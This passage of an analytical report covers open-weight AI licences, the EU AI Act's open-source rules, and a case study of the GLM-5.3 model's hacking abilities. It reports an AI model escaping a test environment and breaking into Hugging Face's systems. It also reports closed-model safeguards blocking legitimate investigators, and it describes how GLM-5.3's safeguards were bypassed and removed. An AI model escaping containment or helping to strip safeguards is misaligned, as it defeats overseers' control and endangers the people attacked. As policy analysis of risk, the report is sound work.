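where d is the chance that the developer notices the breach, s the chance that it can then win a case against the person responsible, F what that person would lose, and G what they gain from the forbidden use. For a large cloud company that resells K3 without an agreement, d is close to 1 and F includes its reputation with every other supplier. A fraudster who runs a model at home makes d very small, and already risks prison for the fraud itself. China's army can ignore an American judge, so s is practically zero.

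Frederik Hvilshøj of the AI company Encord argued in *Why we can’t open-source a solution to A.I.’s ethical issues* (2023) that people who aren't deterred by human rights law won't be deterred by an ethical licence. The argument is persuasive for deliberate attackers, who are the main concern with a model that can break into computers or help design a pathogen. It applies less well to companies that would do something harmful if it were convenient, because they may obey a licence where no law yet covers the harm.

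### How often the terms survive

Use restrictions are common, though most developers don't impose them. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, almost 650,000 of which had a licence. RAIL-type licences covered 12.1% of the licensed models, and ordinary open-source licences covered 61.5%. Among the top 500 models in the 2026 study of model cards, 17.8% had custom licences with a use policy, and another 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy.

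The restrictions tend to disappear as people modify models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of original models with those of modified versions, using data on about 2 million models. It ranked the licences so that 84% of the changes were from a higher-ranked licence to a lower-ranked one, mostly from restrictive to permissive. Seven of the top eight were Gemma, Llama or RAIL licences. Google requires anyone who shares a modified version of Gemma to include its licence terms, so at least some of the people who made these changes probably broke the licence.

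Programmers drop more of the licence terms when they build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected data on 1.6 million models and searched for the popular ones in public programs on GitHub, checking that the code loaded the model and didn't just mention it. They found 136,375 programs using 6,999 models. Of 362,424 links between a model and a program with known licences, 35.5% had a conflict, and in most of those the model's licence restricted uses but the program's was permissive. Only 0.4% of the programs that used such models kept a use-restricting licence.

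A later study by the same group, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a higher but still low rate. Use-restricting licences survived in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. The study traced 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset through a model to an application, across 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. StarCoder, a programming model with a RAIL licence, appeared in 321 applications that declared a licence of their own, and 314 of them had dropped the RAIL terms. The two rates may differ because the later study included only models that named their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

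These rates probably overstate how often people broke a licence. Both studies compared the licence labels on models and programs, but many programs on GitHub contain no weights and fetch the model from Hugging Face when they run. A programmer may reasonably put their own code under the MIT licence without claiming that it covers the model. The rates also depend heavily on how conflicts are counted. When the 2025 study applied the European Commission's table of compatible licences, which leaves out the special terms of AI licences, the rate of conflict fell from 35.5% to 3.2%.

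Carelessness seems to explain much of the loss, because people drop even the mildest conditions, which they have little to gain by ignoring. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 28,724 chains in which every licence was permissive. Only 4.2% of the models included the full licence text, which MIT and Apache 2.0 require. Among applications using models that came with the licence text and copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice.

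None of the studies measured whether people who lost the restrictions did anything forbidden. Most of them probably didn't. But later users may never learn that the restrictions exist, in which case the licence can't influence even those who would have obeyed it.

### Companies, hosting sites and honest users

The best argument for these licences is that many people follow rules once they know them. Companies' lawyers read the terms of the software their staff use, and a clause against surveillance gives an uneasy engineer something to cite. Shared wording can also establish a norm. McDuff and colleagues found that most of the licences they compared overlapped, some almost word for word. They also found that a French government centre for digital regulation prefers open models whose licences forbid unethical use. The OECD's *BigScience OpenRAIL-M License* page lists this successor to BLOOM's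 licence among tools for trustworthy AI.

A licence violation also gives a hosting site a clear reason to remove a model, which can keep a harmful version away from casual users, though not from people who already have it. But a site can remove a model under its own rules even if no licence was violated. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of a model that Yannic Kilcher had trained on an extremist message board, although he had started from GPT-J, whose Apache 2.0 licence does not forbid harmful uses.

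Governments can give licence terms more force. California's AI Transparency Act requires covered developers to make their licensees preserve a model's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the model. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it applies whether or not copyright protects the weights. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly than rely on companies' terms. A direct ban would apply to people who never saw a licence, though it would be hard to enforce against someone working in secret.

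Vague wording is a problem for people who want to comply. BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to "disparage" others, which could cover a harsh book review. Moonshot's condition for K2 is short, but it can also be unclear. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asks whether it applies to someone who only uses Kimi to clean the training data for another model. It was also uncertain whether the condition applied to Composer 2, since Cursor said that about three-quarters of the computing behind that model was its own.

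Some clauses forbid useful work. In the thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that the duty to label machine-written text would affect all of linguistic steganography, the study of hiding messages in ordinary-looking writing. A doctor in a poor country could not legally build a medical assistant on BLOOM, however carefully they tested it. Henderson and Lemley found that companies do not always take such clauses seriously themselves. Several companies' terms forbid professional advice, but their hosted models gave medical, legal and financial advice when asked.

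A use restriction mainly burdens people who are conscientious enough to read it. In the 2000s the programmer Douglas Crockford released a code-checking tool, JSLint, under a licence that required people to use it "for Good, not Evil". IBM's lawyers asked for an exemption because they couldn't be sure what the company's customers would do with the tool, and Crockford gave IBM, its customers and its partners permission to use it for evil.

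## The Open Source AI Definition and the EU AI Act: what counts as open

JSLint doesn't count as open source because of Crockford's joke about good and evil in its licence, and the use restrictions on BLOOM and Llama disqualify them too. Developers want the label because it makes their work easier to adopt. A company's lawyers can approve a standard licence such as Apache 2.0 once, but they have to study every custom licence to find out what it forbids. Nobody owns the term "open source", though, so developers can apply it fairly freely. Özcan and colleagues find that in advanced AI the term often overstates how much a developer has disclosed.

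The open-source label has also had legal value in the European Union since August 2025, when the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, began excusing the developers of some open-source models from duties that other developers have. Regulators and programmers use different tests to decide whether a model counts as open.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative published a definition of open source AI in October 2024, separate from its older definition of open source software. Several groups were working on what counts as open source AI, but Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* gives the Initiative's effort special status because the Initiative already maintains the software definition.

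Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, change it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must publish the weights and the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it. The developer must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

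The Open Source AI Definition doesn't require developers to publish all their training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* requires them to share whatever data they can legally pass on. If the data is on public websites or for sale, they must list where to get it. If it is private, such as patient records, they need only describe it in enough detail for a hospital to build a similar dataset from its own records. The Initiative wanted to allow open medical models, which would be impossible if developers had to publish the records. All Things Open points out that EU law lets developers train on some copyrighted text but not redistribute it. If open models could use only data that anyone may copy, they would have much less training data than closed models.

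Some free-software advocates object that training data is to a model what source code is to a program, so a model released without its data isn't open. The Initiative answers that engineers usually change a finished model by training its weights further, which doesn't require the original data. This is a good answer for changing a model but a weaker one for studying it. A scientist who wants to know whether a model learned about pathogens from laboratory manuals has to search the training text, and if the developer releases only a description of that text, the scientist has to trust the developer.

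Companies object that the definition demands too much. The Decoder quotes Mozilla's Ayah Bdeir as saying the definition goes well beyond what most AI companies disclose. Meta, which called Llama open source, rejected the definition. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet about their data, since a detailed list would help authors who want to sue them.

The definition sets no safety conditions. The Initiative leaves responsible development to a separate discussion, so a model that could help design a pathogen would qualify if its developer published everything required.

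Volunteers who tested the definition passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. They thought BLOOM and Falcon would probably pass if their legal terms changed. Yet the slides in OSPO Alliance's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2025) list both as examples of open-source AI. The Initiative doesn't certify models, so no official ruling can settle such disagreements.

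### The Model Openness Framework

The Linux Foundation's scheme, set out in *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), grades releases by how complete they are. It divides a release into 17 components and sorts them into three classes:

- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, final weights, a technical report, test results and short descriptions of the model and its data.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
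- Class I, "Open Science", adds a full research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them and copies of the weights from intermediate stages of training.

A release with restricted weights gets no class, however much else its developer publishes. The framework also recommends data licences for weights, because MIT and Apache 2.0 were written for software and may not clearly cover them. The same uncertainty makes use restrictions hard to enforce, but here it could harm users, who might later face a developer's demand for royalties on a model they thought was free.

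*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) counts 11 of the framework's components in the Initiative's definition. The definition is stricter than Class III because it requires the training code, but less strict than Class I because it allows a description of data that the developer can't share.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models with up to 375 billion parameters, released by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The team has no connection with Moonshot's Kimi K2. The table compares the six models with DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot published weights, code and some training tools but not the datasets.

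| Model | What the developer published | Open Source AI Definition | Model Openness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | Weights, 380 intermediate and final checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of data, and code; models under Apache 2.0 | Very probably meets it | Class I, or close to it |
| DeepSeek V4 | Weights and code for running them, under MIT; a general account of the data | Fails for lack of training code and data information | Class III at most |
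| Kimi K3 | Weights, code and some training tools; a licence that restricts large resellers | Fails on both data and licence | None |

K2-Horizon's grade is slightly uncertain because the team published the data for the main training stage, but for later stages it published programs that can regenerate the data. Neither test measures the three models' capabilities.

### What the EU exemption removes

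The AI Act's basic rules require developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The Romanian Neurograf model took 4.7 × 10²¹ operations, well below that threshold.

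The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from having to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, since publishing a model's weights reveals little about that data.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemptions. The developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A licence may require credit, or require people to share modified versions on the same terms. It may not limit use to research, demand a separate agreement for commercial use, or add conditions once a product has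 a certain number of users. Llama would therefore not qualify, because its licence adds a condition for products with more than 700 million users.

The Commission allows an open-source licence to forbid uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. A licence with a narrow ban on weapons uses could therefore meet the EU's definition of open source, but it would not meet the Open Source Initiative's. DeepSeek discloses too little about V4's data to meet the Initiative's definition, but the model's MIT licence and published weights fit the EU's.

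A developer can keep the exemption while selling hosting, support or a premium version alongside the free download, as DeepSeek does with hosted access. It loses the exemption if users must buy support to make the model work, or can reach the model only through a website that charges them or shows advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer needs it purely for security.

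### The limit at high capability

The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. A model falls into this class if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that figure if it has equivalent abilities or impact.

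All the basic duties then apply, whatever the licence. The developer must also test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it has met the threshold or will meet it, which can be before training ends. A developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it can't avoid the classification by citing safeguards. This rule is sensible for open weights because users can remove the safeguards.

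Some duties are hard to apply to models with published weights. Protecting the weights from theft serves little purpose once anyone can download them, and the developer can't monitor misuse on other people's machines. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises this difficulty and emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to later users.

People who modify a model rarely take on its developer's duties. The Commission's usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. OpenAI's imagined attacker, with $1 million to spend on gpt-oss, could afford only about a sixth. The $75 fine-tuning job on GLM-5 described earlier uses about 1/94,000 of the threshold. Under this test, someone could remove a model's safeguards and share the result without becoming its provider, though other laws would still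 apply to any crime.

Compute is also an imperfect sign of danger. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, although it took only 10²⁴ operations to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises a fixed threshold because leading developers have doubled their training compute about every six months, and reports a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ operations.

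### Kimi K3 under the Act

Moonshot's K3 generates text and clearly took more than 10²³ operations to train. Moonshot placed the model on the EU market by uploading the weights for anyone in the EU to download. Moonshot is the provider, even though Hugging Face stores the files.

Moonshot AI loses the exemption because its licence requires large resellers to sign a separate agreement with the company. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the $20 million revenue limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The requirement to display K3's name in large products might count as a request for credit, but the Commission gives a compulsory commercial agreement as an example of a term that disqualifies a licence.

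To place K3 above or below 10²⁵, one needs its active parameters, which *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* puts at 104.2 billion, and its training tokens. By the Commission's rule of thumb, it reaches the threshold at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot's earlier model used 15.5 trillion tokens in its main training. With the same number, K3 would have used 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. With the 28.5 trillion tokens that Z.ai used for GLM-5, it would have used 1.8 × 10²⁵. The Act also counts later training and the computing used to make synthetic data, so K3 is probably over the threshold. Its abilities also suggest this. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places K3 very near the frontier at release, second only to Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work.

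The table gives the duties for K3 on either answer, beside those for a weaker model under the MIT licence.

| Duty | MIT-licensed model, no systemic risk | Kimi K3, if no systemic risk | Kimi K3, if systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
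| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Testing and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reports and protection against theft | No | No | Yes |

If Moonshot had used the MIT licence, the last column would be the same. K3 also shows a problem with simply raising the threshold to 10²⁶. It would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach that figure, so the presumption would not cover one of the strongest open-weight models ever released, and the Commission would have to assess the model's abilities instead.

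The same method gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations for training K2-Horizon's largest model, which has 23.6 billion active parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion of the tokens in the team's data were synthetic, but generating them even with a model of 100 billion active parameters would add only 2 × 10²⁴ operations. K2-Horizon should therefore keep the exemption, unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. DeepSeek V4 is much closer to the limit, because its pretraining alone took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

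### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, then evaluate models, then order changes, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Moonshot's June revenue rate of $300 million a year, 3% would be $9 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

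The AI Office is small for this work, with 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies keep their strongest models closed, and the Commission has not announced a comparable case against a developer of open weights.

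Uuk also describes an open letter from civil-society groups and researchers, who complain that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Open weights solve part of this problem because anyone can count K3's parameters and test its abilities, but only Moonshot can provide the number of training tokens.

WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed the main rules for high-risk uses of AI but kept August 2026 as the start of enforcement for models. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, adds that from 2 December the Omnibus bans AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a system from the Act's bans, so this ban can apply to the operators of the modified image generators that Stable Diffusion's licence failed to stop.

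### What an AGI developer would owe

An AGI would almost certainly match or exceed the most advanced models, so its developer would have every duty in the last column of the table, whatever the licence. The Act therefore reduces duties for open models only when they are less capable. It does not forbid anyone to publish an AGI's weights. The developer would have to assess and reduce the risks, and the Commission could order it to withdraw the model, but this would not remove copies already downloaded. For open weights, early notification matters more than the power to order a withdrawal, because it can give officials time to examine a model while its developer still has the only copy.

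The exemption gives developers little financial incentive to release models openly. It saves them some paperwork, which costs little compared with a training run of tens of millions of dollars, and it requires them to let everyone use the model for free. A company such as Moonshot, which charges large hosts to fund its next model, loses the exemption. Amazon or a university can more easily afford to forgo that revenue and keep the exemption.

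The compute threshold would also miss the kind of AGI that OpenCog and the Thousand Brains Project hope to build. A small program that could learn to do most intellectual work on ordinary computers might never reach 10²³ operations, let alone 10²⁵. The Commission could still designate it based on its abilities, but only after noticing them, and by then the program might already be public.

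## GLM-5.3: releasing a model that can build cyberattacks

The European Commission gained the power to inspect AI models on 2 August 2026. Twelve days later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model that can find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Because the company considered this ability risky, it held back the weights for about two weeks before letting anyone download them. Testers in the United States, Britain and Japan have examined this model or its predecessor, so there is more evidence about its dangers than about those of most open releases.

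### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.2 had already worried security specialists. Z.ai released the 744-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, dates the release to 16 June, while SecureWorld's *Alert* gives 13 June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an agent and cost roughly half as much to run. CAISI, however, ranked its hacking skills below those of both models and about level with those of the older Opus 4.6, though probably ahead of every other open-weight model.

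GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's *GLM 5.3* page attributes every improvement to further training. Z.ai calls the new hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The size of the gain may have surprised Z.ai, but the company intended at least part of it.

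Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in steps. At the announcement on 14 August, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled settings. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the most sensitive functions would at first go only to partners and verified users, under a "trusted access" programme. Broader hosted access followed, and on 25 August Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence. Trusted access could not apply to downloaded copies, and Z.ai had already acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used them.

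The company said it had waited because the model is dual-use, meaning that the same skill helps attackers and defenders. It justified publishing the model by pointing to defenders, writing, "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces." ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai and its partners, including two universities, the security firm Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, had found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Some were in Android, Windows and macOS. ChinaTechNews rates more than 1,000 of the flaws medium to high risk, while Axios reports more than 1,000 as critical or high. The difference matters because attackers can often use a medium-risk flaw only in combination with others.

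This order of release also helped Z.ai commercially, because for a few days no other company hosted GLM-5.3. Moonshot had briefly had the same advantage with Kimi K3. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, as ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A flaw is a mistake in a program. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to make the program do something its makers never intended, such as run an attacker's commands. Building an exploit is usually harder than finding the flaw, because an attacker must get past a modern browser's several layers of protection one after another. Z.ai published scores for both finding flaws and building exploits.

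| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Locate and confirm 1,507 known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Complete as many as possible of 869 exploit tasks | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | The same tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 |

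Z.ai labels the last column Fable 5, while the journalists Baptista and Chen give the same figures for Mythos 5, the version of that model with fewer safeguards. Either way, GLM-5.3 had caught up at confirming flaws, where GLM-5.2 was already close, but was still well behind at exploiting them.

In ExploitBench, a model receives a flawed copy of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and earns credit for each stage between crashing the engine and taking full control. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% is therefore not the share of cases in which it took full control. Z.ai ran the test itself, but CAISI's July results for two of the same models were only slightly lower. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's test and 24.4% in Z.ai's, and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and 40.0%. The similar results make Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 easier to believe.

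A model's high score on known flaws does not show how many new ones it will find. noze's *GLM 5.3* points out that in the original CyberGym paper, people sorted through 759 crashes and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws, about one per 84 crashes.

### How far behind the open models are

To measure the gap between open and closed models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for an earlier closed model with results similar to the open model's and counts the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

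AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with difficulty ranging from the level of a technically trained beginner to that of someone with ten years in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also gave each model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

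AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results overstate what the models could do against a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. It also warned against using its figures to predict how soon open models would match the large jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

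In the spring, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could exploit 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run its own commands, while no other model managed even one in the standard set-up. About four months after that jump, the open model GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, concluded by late September that such models had "now arrived" in open form. The hosting company Donweb's article *GLM 5.3* gives the main result as working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts for GLM-5.3, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

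If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% for GLM-5.3 and 13.7% for Mythos Preview. With numbers this small, two equally good models would differ by six or more successes over half the time. The test therefore gives no good reason to think GLM-5.3 is worse at this task, though it can't show that the two are equal.

The gap is longer on a broader measure, an index that Epoch AI compiles from several tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses this index to rank GLM-5.3 first among open models, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 may be unusually good at exploits and weaker at the rest of an attack. The security firm Irregular found that it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks even once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,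 researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model.

Two government bodies also tested GLM-5.3. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged the model the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, as Fasano and colleagues report. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

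### Safeguards, and Anthropic's interest in the result

CAISI had found in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request looked. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step, perhaps because security professionals do the same work legitimately.

Fasano and colleagues found that simulated attackers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026) reported that people had also removed the model's safeguards and were sharing the altered copies. These copies matter more for open weights, because stronger refusals would have made casual misuse harder but would not have protected anyone from a person using an altered copy.

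Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it would gain if customers or governments turned against open weights. In June, after the US government had cut off access to Fable 5, Anthropic emphasised that every other model it tested, including an open one, could produce the exploit at issue. In September it emphasised how much an open model was adding to attackers' abilities. Each statement suited the company at the time, though both can be true, since the June dispute concerned a simple exploit and GLM-5.3 can build difficult ones.

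Other evidence supports Anthropic's finding about GLM-5.3's ability. Le Fil IA reports that CAISI's test results matched it, and Z.ai's own scores are consistent with it. The comparison of safeguards needs more caution because Anthropic was testing its own products against a competitor's, and Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write an exploit only three months earlier.

### What the release added

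The danger of the release depends on what attackers could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing this: identifying the threat, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence that the open model adds to the risk, asking how easily people can defend against the added risk, and stating the uncertainties and assumptions. The paper found too little research to say how much open models added to the danger of cyberattacks.

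One threat to examine is a criminal group that can run ordinary hacking tools but can't write a browser exploit. The group would wait for the browser's developers to fix a flaw, have the model build an exploit from the fix, and attack people who haven't yet received the update. This threat is narrower than "cyberattacks" in general and close to what the tests measured.

The risk existed before August, since skilled people already wrote such exploits and criminals could buy them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed better results than Mythos in several tests. Kimi K3, whose weights came out four weeks before GLM-5.3's, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's table, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% is fairly counted as a gain of 22 points. Fable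 5, a closed model, scores higher than GLM-5.3 but has safeguards meant to catch this kind of request, so the risk GLM-5.3 adds relative to closed models depends on how well their safeguards hold.

Existing defences were also considerable. Browsers update themselves, usually within days, and isolate web pages from the rest of the computer. Companies monitor their networks for intruders. Model hosts can notice an attacker and close the account, the one defence that open weights remove completely. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks the privacy of running a model without an outside host matters more than the model's skill at any single task. Criminal groups could direct teams of agents through every stage of a break-in, with no host able to see them.

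The strongest evidence that GLM-5.3 adds to the risk is the low cost of building attacks with it. Le Fil IA reports that Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version, to build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study that matches the criminal group's plan almost exactly. Firefox's developers publish fixes in its open source code before users receive the update. In the study, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each, and a victim would need to click only once. Open code and an open model made each other more dangerous here, because anyone could read the fixes and run a model able to turn them into attacks.

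A low success rate does little to protect people here, because an attacker could make every attempt on a private machine before touching anyone else's computer. At one success in eight attempts, the attacker would need about eight tries on average. Some flaws would take many more, and some would never yield an exploit.

None of these studies measured how much difference GLM-5.3 makes to actual criminals, for example by giving it to one group of moderately skilled people and older tools to another, then comparing what each could achieve. An exploit is also only part of a profitable crime. Criminals still have to get victims to a web page, stay hidden in their systems and collect the money, and Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 is much less reliable over a whole operation.

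Some of the additional risk is easy to reduce. Firefox's developers could shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it, or hold back the most revealing repairs until the update is ready. Hospitals and factories would find this advice harder to follow, because updating their software can mean switching machines off.

This assumes that performance on known flaws predicts what attackers will do with new ones, and that nobody else would soon have published a similar model. The second assumption is doubtful because open models were improving quickly. But even if a similar model would have appeared three months later, the release still gave defenders that much less time to prepare.

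The evidence indicates that GLM-5.3 made it cheaper and more private to turn a published fix into an attack, and that this risk was much smaller with earlier open models. It is unknown how many more people will suffer attacks as a result.

### Attacks and defence so far

By 6 October, six weeks after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Donweb's *GLM 5.3* article reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made this point in his newsletter and argued that it weakened the case for banning open models. His observation deserves some weight, since an enormous effect might well have been visible by then, but it can't settle the matter. A downloaded model sends no logs to its developer, and investigators often take months to reconstruct a break-in. Even then, they may not learn which model the intruder used.

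In August, researchers at the security firm Dream reported that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. A downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 can't have been responsible, because the report came out the week the model was announced, before its weights were public.

In one of the summer's best-known incidents, OpenAI's closed models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Safeguards on leading American models prevented those models from helping with Hugging Face's investigation, so its staff used GLM-5.2 instead. This is the best-documented benefit to defenders, and it follows directly from open weights. Safeguards that can't distinguish investigators from intruders block both, and only people with their own copy of a model can choose to run it without such safeguards.

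Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In the same article, the AI safety specialist Henry Papadatos replies that this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos is right about hospitals. A defence can stop millions of attacks only if the people at risk install it, and the slow uptake of fixes for Heartbleed suggests that many may not do so quickly. Delangue's argument is stronger for companies with their own security teams.

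Defenders can also benefit from a model that isn't released to everyone. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. That is about four times Z.ai's 2,436, though the two projects may not have counted flaws in the same way. But someone has to choose the participants in such a programme, and a government can cut them off, as Washington's order in June did to the European Union's cybersecurity agency, whereas no government can cut off an organisation that has already downloaded GLM-5.3.

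Both approaches are limited by the number of people who can repair the flaws that models find. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, but Linux's maintainers were already struggling to keep up with reports from AI tools. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, whereas a maintainer has to read every report, including the mistaken ones. This should get easier for maintainers if models become as good at writing fixes as they are at finding flaws. A column in Lawfare argues that keeping models like Mythos 5 from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should focus on securing systems and prepare for a world in which everyone can run such a model on a desktop computer. Better security would help regardless of what developers publish, but it takes years, which is a reason to value even a few months' delay.

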